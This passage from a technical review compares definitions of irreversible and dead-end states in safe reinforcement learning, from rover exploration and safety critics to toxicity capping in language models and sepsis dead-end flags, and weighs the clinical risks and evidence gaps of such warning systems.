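Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs can run controlled tests. They have proposed several definitions of a point of no return, some of which predate the concept of a dead-end. The definitions differ on whether an irreversible step has to be a bad one.

### Can the agent get back?

Most programs that learn by trial and error assume *ergodicity*, which means that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other state, so no mistake is final. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. A model helicopter can't fly again after a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift can't get back up.

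Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time. A policy is safe at level δ if some return policy then brings the agent back to its starting state with probability at least δ. For a helicopter with δ = 0.98, at least 98% of recalls should end in a safe landing.

They argue that safety in this sense is a property of policies, not states, because it can depend on how often the agent visits a state. If a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, a rover that crosses it once and comes back is safe at a level of 0.98, but the bridge has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred crossings.

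Warnings about single treatments have the same weakness. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability 0.05 in each four-hour step, and a safe alternative is always available. Its value in the death copy assumes the best care from the next step on, so it is −0.05 every time, well short of the yellow threshold of −0.15. Yet if clinicians give the treatment in all 18 steps of a record, 60 per cent of patients end up in a dead-end.

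Moldovan and Abbeel also reject calculating safety from an average model. Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, and each is equally likely. In the average model, the door opens on half of all tries, so an agent that keeps trying will get through. In reality, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck forever. Learning from patient records can go wrong in the same way if the state doesn't include earlier failures. A drug that always works for half the patients and never for the rest then looks as if it may still work for a patient it has already failed to help.

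Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The method instead calculates a lower bound on the chance of returning home. It first finds the best way home from every state, then explores only where the bound stays above δ.

They tested it on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. Without a safety rule, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units in 15,000 steps. At safety levels of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, it reduced the uncertainty by 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975 units. The rover therefore learned more with a safety rule than without one, though this was one simulated area, and a safety level of 1 was impossible there.

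### Irreversible but harmless

A rover stuck in a crater has failed as an explorer, even if it is undamaged, because it can't leave. For a patient, an irreversible step may be what everyone hopes for, such as discharge after recovery, which ends the stay for good. In the model that Fatemi and colleagues use, death and recovery are equally irreversible because both are terminal states, which no transition leaves, and they differ only in their rewards.

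| Event | Can later treatment undo it? | Does death follow whatever the treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure falls, then rises after fluid | Yes | No |
| Discharge after recovery | No | No |
| Permanent kidney failure, with survival on dialysis | No | No |
| Organs damaged beyond repair | No | Yes |

Only the last row describes a dead-end. A rule that required every action to be reversible would also warn against discharge. DeD misses the harm in the third row, because it counts survival with permanent kidney failure as a recovery. A treatment that destroyed every patient's kidneys but killed no one would have the best possible value, 0, in the death copy.

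Some methods learn from experience which states are irreversible. The method in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives any step into an irreversible state a reward below the lowest ordinary reward, so the agent learns to avoid all such steps. This suits a robot that can't pick itself up after a fall, but it would be wrong where some irreversible steps are good.

The method uses binary search to find the first irreversible state in a robot's run, which works because every later state is irreversible too. A supervisor checks the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps needs about ten checks. The same search would work for a dead-end, since a patient never leaves one, and a record of 18 steps would need at most five checks. But somebody would have to know whether the patient could still have been saved at each step checked.

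Other researchers treat safety and the ability to return as separate questions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a method that limits a rover to steps there is good reason to consider safe and also ensures that it can return. The method needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) likewise distinguishes between exploration that preserves a way back and exploration that respects fixed limits.

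### Irrecoverable states and safety critics

The *irrecoverable state* is much closer to the dead-end. Thomas, Luo and Ma, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), use the term for a state that isn't yet unsafe, but from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. An engineer lists the unsafe states, and the program works out which other states inevitably lead to them.

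A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 20 metres ahead, the car is still undamaged but will hit the wall within 1.4 seconds, even with the brakes fully on.

Thomas, Luo and Ma assume that a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. For the car at this speed, 2.5 seconds is enough, so a program that looks that far ahead will recognise every irrecoverable state. Intensive care has no guaranteed limit, because machines and drugs may keep a patient alive for days after the last chance of recovery. Their definition of an irrecoverable state also assumes that each action has one fixed result, whereas the definition of a dead-end allows for chance.

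A *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an agent is to violate a safety constraint if it takes a given action now and then follows a given policy. The agent avoids actions whose estimate is above a threshold. The estimate depends on which policy the critic assumes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, although an expert could have steered back in time.

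If the critic assumes the learner's own policy, it flags all narrow roads as dangerous, and the learner never gets enough practice to prove it wrong, whereas a critic that assumes the best possible driving flags only the places where even an expert would crash. Similarly, a mortality score reflects the care patients actually received, while the values in Theorem 1 assume the best possible treatment.

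### Off-policy classification

In 2019, two years before DeD, Irpan and colleagues proposed off-policy classification, a method for ranking policies using existing data, without trying them out. According to Fatemi and colleagues, who compare it with DeD in their appendix, the method sorts states and actions into *feasible* ones, from which success is still possible, and *catastrophic* ones, from which it isn't. A policy that enters a catastrophic state has already failed, so there is no need to know what it would have done next.

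The sorting uses positive-unlabelled classification, which learns from labelled examples of one class and a mix of unlabelled cases. This suits patient charts because only recoveries give a definite label.

Fatemi and colleagues added the comparison after discussions with reviewers. They list these differences:

- Irpan's method has no equivalent of a rescue state. "Feasible" means only that success is possible, not that it is certain with the right choices.
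- It ranks whole policies. It doesn't identify the actions to avoid, and it has no security condition.
- It labels every state and action as 0 or 1, so it can't express a risk in between. The invented patient's two possible next states, with best chances of 0.9 and 0.4, are both feasible.
- It doesn't connect values to probabilities of a bad outcome, as the reward of −1 without discounting does in DeD.
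- Its guarantee is a lower limit on a policy's success, which drops below zero when episodes are long and the environment is dangerous and random. Such a limit guarantees nothing, since no policy can succeed less than 0 per cent of the time.

Fatemi and colleagues overstate one of these differences. They call the dead-end a "more extreme condition" than a catastrophic state because death is certain from a dead-end under every policy, while success from a catastrophic state has probability 0. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, as in hospital records, the two conditions are the same. DeD does add the scale of risk between the two extremes and the warnings about single treatments.

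### Robots that avoid dead-ends

Zhang and colleagues cite both the 2021 and 2023 medical studies and use the idea of a dead-end to train simulated robots. Their system has a *task policy* trained to reach a goal and a *recovery policy* trained only to prevent violations. When the safety critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky, the recovery policy acts instead. An earlier method, Recovery RL, has the same structure, but its critic estimates risk as if the task policy will choose all later actions. Zhang's critic estimates risk as if the recovery policy will choose them, so it should block fewer harmless actions.

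They prove that this keeps an agent out of dead-ends if a violation always follows within $H$ steps of entering one and the result of every action is certain. The critic discounts later violations by a factor of, say, 0.9 per step. With $H$ = 5, an action that leads into a dead-end has an estimated cost of at least 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and an action that leads to a safe state has a cost of 0. A threshold of 0.59 separates the two kinds of action.

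When outcomes are random, an action with a 50 per cent chance of leading into a dead-end has a cost of no more than 0.45, so the rule would allow it. To address this, Zhang and colleagues set a lower threshold in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Both the critic and the recovery policy learn from two million recorded steps before the task policy starts training, and stay fixed afterwards. Half of the steps come from training an ordinary program with no safety rule, and half from random actions. The researchers added the random half because the failures in the other half were too similar. They trained the critic with a method that never evaluates untried actions. The recovery policy may still choose such an action, since an unknown action is better than one that is certain to fail.

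The tests took place in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a target without entering marked areas. Any violation ended the run. Each cell below gives the result for a program with no safety rule, then Recovery RL, then Zhang's method.

| Task | Violations in training | Test runs with a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 / 311 / 119 | 4.3% / 3.8% / 2.3% | 2.8 / 2.8 / 2.9 |
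| DynamicEnv | 3,330 / 92 / 86 | 51.9% / 0% / 1.8% | 17.4 / 7.5 / 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 / 408 / 236 | 75.3% / 7.8% / 3.5% | 12.6 / 1.2 / 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 / 1,006 / 786 | 73.0% / 4.3% / 9.1% | 16.7 / 1.8 / 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 / 546 / 706 | 90.8% / 22.0% / 4.8% | 17.0 / 7.0 / 7.0 |

Zhang's method greatly reduces violations and, in four of the five tasks, loses little or no reward. On CarGoal1, however, Recovery RL and WCSAC, a method that measures risk by CVaR, had fewer violations in testing. WCSAC's violation rate in testing was 3.5 per cent, but it had 6,199 violations in training.

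The failure counts for training leave out failures in the two million recorded steps. There must have been many, since those steps came from random actions and a program without safety rules. The method moves much of the harm to the earlier data collection, which is acceptable in a simulator.

The researchers also added the trained recovery policy to programs that had trained without it. On PointGoal1, this cut violations from 75.3 per cent of test runs to none in 500, while the reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. The recovery policy chose 27.5 per cent of the actions on that task and 78 per cent on DoggoGoal1, where it acted more as the main controller than as a safeguard.

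All the methods in the comparison date from 2018 to 2021. The results show that the proposed method improved on the methods of that time, but they don't show how it compares with the safe-learning methods of 2025 and 2026. All the robots were simulated.

### Capping toxic text

*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, by Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), applies the security cap to text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the next token takes the place of the treatment. The bad outcome is a finished text that readers would find toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

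Whether a text is toxic is often debatable, so the method uses a relaxed definition. A *β-dead-end* is a state from which the text will end up toxic with probability at least β. If a token leads to one with probability λ or more, the token's own probability must be at most 1 − βλ. With β = 0.9, a token that always leads to a β-dead-end may have a probability of at most 0.1. As in the medical version, capping each token's probability at $1 + Q_D^*$ guarantees this limit.

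Cao and colleagues changed how the network learns, however. The Bellman equation uses the value of the best next token, and among tens of thousands of tokens the network will nearly always overestimate at least one, which makes every state look safe. They therefore use the token that actually came next in the training data. The estimates describe how texts usually continue rather than the best way they could continue, so they resemble a mortality score more than a search for dead-ends. The guarantee still holds, for the same reason that it would if DeD estimated the value of what clinicians actually do.

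To produce training data, the researchers took the first 11 tokens of online comments and had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, write ten continuations of each. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, and the researchers kept only the most and least toxic of each ten. This pulls the estimated risks toward the middle, because the remaining pair gives an estimate of one in two whether one or nine of the ten continuations are toxic. The caps are therefore a practical tool here, not exact probabilities.

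A setting, ε, makes the caps stricter by removing any token whose hope is below ε and lowering the caps on the rest. With ε = 0.3, a token with a hope of 0.25 is removed, and a cap of 0.5 drops to (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29. The table shows the results on about 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

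| GPT-2 XL | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No caps | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| ε = 0 | 30.8% | 17.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 23.8% | 17.6 |
| ε = 0.2 | 16.3% | 18.5 |
| ε = 0.3 | 10.1% | 21.6 |

The plain caps halve toxicity without raising perplexity. They may not reduce it further partly because caps are weak when there are many options, as with the 25 treatments. For example, a token with a hope of 0.05 and a probability of 0.03 is already under its cap, so the cap does not lower it. Removing such tokens altogether works better, until the model begins to lose good options.

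The same small network, trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, also reduced toxicity in GPT-3 from 53.8 to 4.9 per cent, although GPT-3 is more than a thousand times its size. Threats fell less than most other kinds of toxicity, and a simpler filter reduced them more in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suspect that the classifier missed many threats because they made up only 0.3 per cent of the comments it was trained on.

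That filter writes up to four continuations and keeps the first one that scores well, or the least toxic if none does. Alone, it brought GPT-2 XL to 17.4 per cent, about the same as the caps at ε = 0.2, but it can take four times as much computation. On 150 prompts, human raters compared the caps at ε = 0.3 with self-debiasing, another method. They judged the capped text less toxic in 26.6 per cent of comparisons and more toxic in 15.3 per cent, with no clear difference in grammar or coherence.

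*Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) restates the method before presenting its own way to steer text. Newer comparisons suggest other methods now perform better than it. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) doesn't include the capped models, but both papers tested DExperts, which steers text with one toxic and one non-toxic model. In 2023, for non-toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts was 6.0 per cent with the caps and 11.8 per cent with DExperts. The 2025 table gives 12.8 per cent for DExperts and 2.6 per cent for DPO, which retrains the model. The comparison is rough, since the base models differ.

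Cao's network also works only with models that share its vocabulary. *UniDetox* (2025) avoids this by using GPT-2 XL to generate training text, which then made three other models less toxic, including LLaMA2-7B, which has a different vocabulary. The caps still have one advantage over both methods, because they don't change the language model's parameters.

### What a hospital lacks

Cao and colleagues could continue the same text ten times and see which versions turned out badly, but doctors cannot treat the same patient ten times from the same hour with different doses. Sepsis data may also share the problem Zhang and colleagues had with failures that were too similar. Clinicians tend to respond to a crisis in similar ways, so their records may contain few of the varied failures that a critic needs, and no one can give patients a million random treatments to supply them.

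Safety violations are also easier to identify outside medicine. In Safety Gym, researchers mark the forbidden areas, and the simulator records a violation immediately. The toxicity classifier makes mistakes, but researchers can check it against human readers or train it on more threats. The death labels in MIMIC are harder to correct because of withdrawn treatment and the 48-hour limit.

Researchers can also test a robot's recovery policy. If Zhang's critic rates a state as survivable, they can put the robot in that state, switch on the recovery policy and count the crashes. The D-network's estimate for a patient similarly implies that some sequence of fluid and vasopressor doses would keep the risk of death down to a certain level. In many cases no clinician has ever given that sequence, and the network can raise a flag without specifying it. Researchers could extract the sequence by taking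 the treatment with the best value at each step, but they would then have a treatment recommendation, with all the problems of the systems that DeD was meant to replace.

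## Is advice to avoid safer than advice to treat?

Fatemi and colleagues built DeD to warn against treatments because they think records can't reveal the best one. A warning is safer than a recommendation if it rules out only a few treatments and the clinician's usual choice is good. With stricter thresholds, though, a warning system rules out more treatments and begins to act like a recommendation system.

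### The case for avoidance

A computer has to compare all 25 treatments to find the best one in a state, and the value of each depends on every treatment that might follow. Finding a bad treatment can take much less information. Suppose 100 patients in some state got a very high dose of vasopressor and 90 of them died. Allowing for chance, the risk of death is between about 83 and 95 per cent. A clinician can act on that without knowing whether the risk with the best alternative is 20 or 40 per cent.

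Fatemi and colleagues add that many offline methods keep a learned policy close to what clinicians did, even where clinicians did badly. DeD instead uses bad outcomes as examples of what to avoid.

A wrong warning also tends to do less harm than a wrong recommendation. Suppose the usual treatment for patients in some state carries a 20 per cent risk of death, and the records measure this accurately. Each of the other 24 treatments has a true risk of 30 per cent, but few patients received them, so their estimated risks have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. There is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the 24 looks safer than the usual treatment, and the lowest estimate is about 10 per cent on average. A system that recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated risk will therefore nearly always pick a worse one, raising the patient's risk from 20 to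 30 per cent.

A system that flags every treatment with an estimated risk above 40 per cent wrongly flags about four of the 24 treatments. But it doesn't flag the usual treatment, so these mistakes don't affect a clinician who would have given that anyway.

This advantage depends on the clinician having a good default. DeD still compares treatments, because its training uses the highest value among the 25 treatments in the next state. The maximum that distorts recommendations therefore affects the warnings too.

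### Harms that go unflagged

Suppose one of the 24 treatments is dangerous, with a true risk of 60 per cent. With the same random errors, the system flags it 98 per cent of the time. If overestimated values make its risk look 25 percentage points lower on average, the system flags it only 31 per cent of the time.

The bias affects a warning system's only task. A recommendation system with the same bias would seldom suggest this treatment, because others would usually look better. The bias may be why DeD missed most of the dying patients in 2021. The conservative penalty in the 2023 method works against it.

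A missed danger adds no harm only if clinicians ignore the absence of a flag and choose the treatment they would have chosen anyway. A clinician who is unsure about a dose may take its absence as approval. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it, can cause harm even when a model is accurate.

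The same paper argues that uncertainty should change what a system does, for example by making it defer to a clinician or ask for more information. DeD can only flag a treatment or leave it unflagged, so an unflagged treatment may be one that hundreds of patients received and survived or one that nobody tried.

### From warning to recommendation

If a system flags 24 of the 25 treatments, it has recommended the remaining one. The thresholds determine how many treatments it flags. The table uses the invented state above, without the dangerous treatment, and assumes that both networks give the same estimates.

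| Estimated risk that triggers a flag | Usual treatment (true risk 20%) | Others flagged, on average | Others left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Not flagged | 3.8 of 24 | 20.2 |
| 25% (the red flag) | Not flagged | 16.6 of 24 | 7.4 |
| 15% (the yellow flag) | Flagged | 22.4 of 24 | 1.6 |

At the yellow threshold, the system flags the best treatment because its risk is above 15 per cent, which is correct by the system's own rule. On average, it leaves one or two other treatments unflagged, but only because it greatly underestimates their risk, which is actually 30 per cent. A clinician who follows the advice gives a worse treatment, just as with the recommendation system. In about one case in five, the system flags every treatment.

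This will happen in any state where even the best care carries a moderate risk. A warning could compare the flagged treatment with the one the clinician would otherwise give, but the records don't support that comparison.

*The Evidence Ladder* argues that a system shouldn't represent firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can trade them against other gains. This is one reason to keep prohibitions separate from recommendations, but it supports a fixed list, drawn up by clinicians, of forbidden treatments such as a dose that nobody should give to a patient with a certain condition. DeD's list instead comes from the same uncertain estimates as a recommendation would.

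### When the remaining advice is to do nothing

One of the 25 treatments is to give neither fluids nor a vasopressor, so warning against the other 24 amounts to advice to withhold both.

Confounding by indication could produce this result. If every combination with fluid or vasopressor looked as deadly as the harmless drug did in the earlier example, all 24 would have a red flag and "neither" would have none. A clinician who trusted the flags would then stop the treatments that keep up the blood pressure of a patient in shock.

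Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, found a system that had learned to reduce care as patients got worse. They trained a model to imitate the doses in MIMIC-III sepsis records. They then took real patient histories and replaced all the lactate readings with one fixed value, leaving the other measurements unchanged. They did this for 15 values, from very low to very high.

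High lactate is normally a reason for more treatment, but the model's average dose fell by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate and recovered only partly at the highest values. A second model, which didn't receive earlier doses as input and also learned from outcomes, raised its doses by about 10 per cent. The first model would still have done better on the usual scores, since it matched clinicians' doses more closely and had a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

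Ren and Liao attribute this to comfort care. Staff and families often decide to stop treatment for patients with very high lactate, so recorded doses fall as lactate rises. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't include the goals of care, so it remains an inference. Very high lactate with otherwise unchanged readings is also rare in real patients, so the model was partly extrapolating.

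DeD would probably learn something different from the same patients, because it doesn't copy doses. When staff stop a vasopressor and the patient dies, DeD assigns a lower value to the low dose. Comfort care would therefore tend to produce warnings against withholding treatment, which is the safer error. But these deaths would also lower the value DeD assigns to the patient's state, and a flag on that state might persuade staff to stop treatment.

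Researchers could run Ren and Liao's test on DeD with little effort by raising lactate step by step and recording which of the 25 treatments DeD flags. If it flagged more vasopressor treatments as lactate rose but left "neither" unflagged, nobody should use it for advice on treatments, however well its flags predict death.

### A call for help or a reason to stop

Staff may take a flag on a patient's state as a call to examine the patient at once, or as a sign that further treatment is pointless. The method's name makes the second reading more likely, although a red flag requires an estimated risk of only 25 per cent for the median treatment.

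Suppose 100 patients get a flag, and 40 of them would die with usual care. For 90 patients, the flag brings a doctor to the bedside sooner, which prevents a tenth of the deaths among them, or about four. For the other ten, staff take the flag to mean that the patient can't be saved and limit treatment. All ten die, including six who would have lived. Overall, the flag causes about two more deaths than it prevents, even though staff used it as intended for 90 of the 100 patients. The extra deaths would also make the flag look more accurate, as with any self-fulfilling prophecy.

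Fatemi and colleagues intend flags on treatments to narrow the doctor's options, and flags on patients' states to prompt immediate attention before it is too late. They warn against using the method to deny treatment, and write that nobody should read a flag as a "binary treat/don't treat decision". They also consider overtreatment dangerous, because intensive care staff tend to do too much in the hope of saving a patient, and every extra intervention is another chance of error.

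The last point is a fair defence of warnings against treatments. Too much fluid can harm sepsis patients, and a tool that only ever suggests more would not help them. The other replies are instructions to users, which the method does not enforce. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* repeats the instruction not to exclude patients, and adds that the researchers have not validated the newer version thoroughly enough for immediate use. Only a study in a hospital can show whether staff would follow such instructions.

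### Offering several good treatments

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, propose a middle way between advice to avoid and advice to treat. Their system gives the clinician a set of treatments that are nearly as good as the best one. The clinician chooses among them using information the model lacks, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

The set for state $s$ is

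$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}.$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best value achievable from state $s$, and $\zeta$ is the loss the designers accept, for example 5 per cent. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of treatment $a$ if the clinician then always picks the worst treatment in each set.

This pessimistic assumption prevents small losses from adding up. If each choice could lose 5 per cent of the best possible value and were judged as if perfect care would follow, 18 choices in a row could leave as little as 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 per cent, of that value. With the worst-case rule, the total loss stays within 5 per cent. DeD has no such protection, but it could use the same rule by assuming that clinicians will later choose the worst unflagged treatment.

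Tang and colleagues prove that such sets exist and are unique if no state can recur and no reward is negative. Neither condition holds for their sepsis data, where patients can return to an earlier state and the reward is −100 for death and +100 for survival. They used 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III, sorted their conditions into 750 states, and considered a treatment in a state only if it appeared there at least five times in the training data.

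With a 5 per cent margin, half the states had more than one treatment in the set, and most sets contained similar doses of fluid. Healthier states had more alternatives than sicker ones, partly because of how the rule handles negative values. If the best value in a state is −20, the threshold is 95 per cent of that, or −19, which no treatment can reach. The system then recommends only the best treatment. This happens for the patients with the highest predicted risk of death, for whom a wrong recommendation may matter most.

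The system sometimes rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that "doing 'everything' or 'nothing' leads to a similar outcome". That would fit a dead-end, but the rule forms sets only where the best value isn't negative, so these pairs must come from states in which the model predicted at least about as many survivors as deaths. The model may have overestimated very sick patients' chances of survival, or it may have grouped patients who needed large doses with others who needed none.

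Estimates of the system's performance are also hard to believe. On the scale from −100 to 100, the clinicians scored 73.1, while two estimation methods gave the sets 84.3 and 89.7. That would mean cutting deaths from roughly 13 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent, whereas the randomised trials of fluids and vasopressors found differences of only a percentage point or two. Tang and colleagues say that evaluating policies on records has serious limits, and that they aimed to find reasonable sets.

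A set of near-best treatments and a list of warnings fail in different ways. Suppose the usual treatment gives an 80 per cent chance of survival, and a rare one has an inflated estimate of 95 per cent. A set with a 5 per cent margin admits only treatments above about 90 per cent, so the inflated estimate excludes the usual treatment. DeD's red threshold stays at 75 per cent, so it doesn't flag the usual treatment. But if the best treatment gives a 50 per cent chance, DeD flags every treatment and doesn't help in choosing between them, while the set still contains at least one.

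Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, limit the options without using learned values. Their system advises on two ventilator settings, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It can suggest a change of only one step up or down from the current settings. This prevents sudden jumps, but because the system makes a new decision every hour, the recommended settings can still change a lot in half a day.

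They also trained 69,120 models on 1,118 intensive-care admissions for covid-19 and found 17,182 policies that scored well. When they changed how much weight the reward gave to breathing measurements relative to final outcomes, 44 per cent of those policies no longer did well. DeD avoids this problem because its reward has only one component, death. Researchers could still try a similar check by counting deaths within 90 days instead of 48 hours and seeing which flags remain.

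### Alerts in working hospitals

A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since February 2023 found no study that had run dead-end flags on current patients, even in silent mode, where the computer records the flags but doesn't show them to staff. The search didn't cover medical journals or hospital reports, so such a study may exist.

The nearest comparison is with alerts that tell staff a patient may have sepsis. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* is the protocol for SCREEN, a large randomised trial of one such alert. The alert uses qSOFA, a short bedside version of the SOFA score. It goes to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician must acknowledge it.

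The trial randomised 45 wards in five hospitals. For the first two months, the alert ran in every ward but stayed hidden. Every two months after that, the researchers made it visible in five more wards, until all 45 could see it in the last of ten periods. Across the trial, the alert was visible in half of all ward-periods. The planned sample was 65,250 patients, and the main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days.

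The hidden alert gives the trial a fair comparison group. Researchers can compare deaths among patients whose alerts were hidden with deaths among similar patients whose nurses saw the alert. The main weakness is timing, because wards with a visible alert are more common late in the trial. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards took in covid-19 patients during the study, which could distort the comparison if these patients were unevenly spread over time.

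Neither document reports results, so they can't show whether the alert reduced deaths or how much work it created. If the acknowledgement rule applied to dead-end flags, with two acknowledgements for each first flag, DeD at its 2023 settings would require about 300 acknowledgements per 1,000 patients, and DistDeD at α = 0.1 about 1,450. *The Evidence Ladder* lists alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because there are too many alerts, as a harm that accuracy alone doesn't prevent.

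Even a clear benefit in SCREEN would be weak evidence about dead-end flags. A sepsis alert on a general ward can reveal an illness nobody has noticed, and the response is well known. The patients in the dead-end studies were already in intensive care, where nurses check them about once an hour. A flag there is useful only if it adds to what staff can already see, and it doesn't indicate what they should do.

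### How far the method is from use

*The Evidence Ladder* sorts research on reinforcement learning in healthcare into six rungs, each with its own question. The paper doesn't discuss dead-ends, but the questions are easy to apply to DeD and DistDeD.

| Rung | Question | Dead-end methods |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model represent the clinical decision faithfully? | Partly: the reward is simple, but it counts any survival as recovery, and the treatments leave out surgery and ventilation |
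| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Not for treatments, because the records lack many of the clinicians' reasons |
| Estimation | Would the advice improve outcomes? | No estimate; the studies measure how often flags precede death |
| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible changes? | Partly: researchers varied thresholds and the amount of data, but not the hospital |
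| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | No study found |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after adoption? | Not in use |

Higher rungs depend on the lower ones, so the 2023 stress tests can't make up for the gap at identification. The method hasn't got past the first rung for warnings about treatments. Warnings about states are in a better position because they don't need a causal claim, but they haven't been tested at another hospital. The status label from *The Evidence Ladder* that fits is "retrospective analysis".

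The paper recommends moving from replay and simulation to external validation, then silent deployment, limited decision support and controlled trials. For dead-end flags, the next step is therefore external validation. Researchers would apply the networks and thresholds from Boston unchanged to another hospital's records, and compare them with SOFA and an ordinary mortality score at the same rate of false alarms. If the flags did no better than SOFA, there would be little reason to move on to the later steps.

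A silent test could follow, with hidden flags as in SCREEN. It would show how early the flags come in live use. DeD averages measurements over four hours, so a live flag has to wait until that period ends and the laboratory has reported. Researchers could also ask staff each day whether they had decided to limit treatment, which the records don't reliably show.

In the 2021 test data, about 23 in every 1,000 patients were in a red state four hours before their last record, few enough that independent clinicians could read the full chart of nearly every one.

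A silent test can't show whether acting on a flag helps. To find out, researchers would have to randomise wards or patients to visible or hidden flags and compare deaths. They should also record how often, and how soon, staff withdraw life support in each group. If withdrawals came earlier where staff could see the flags, the researchers would need to pause enrolment until they found out why.
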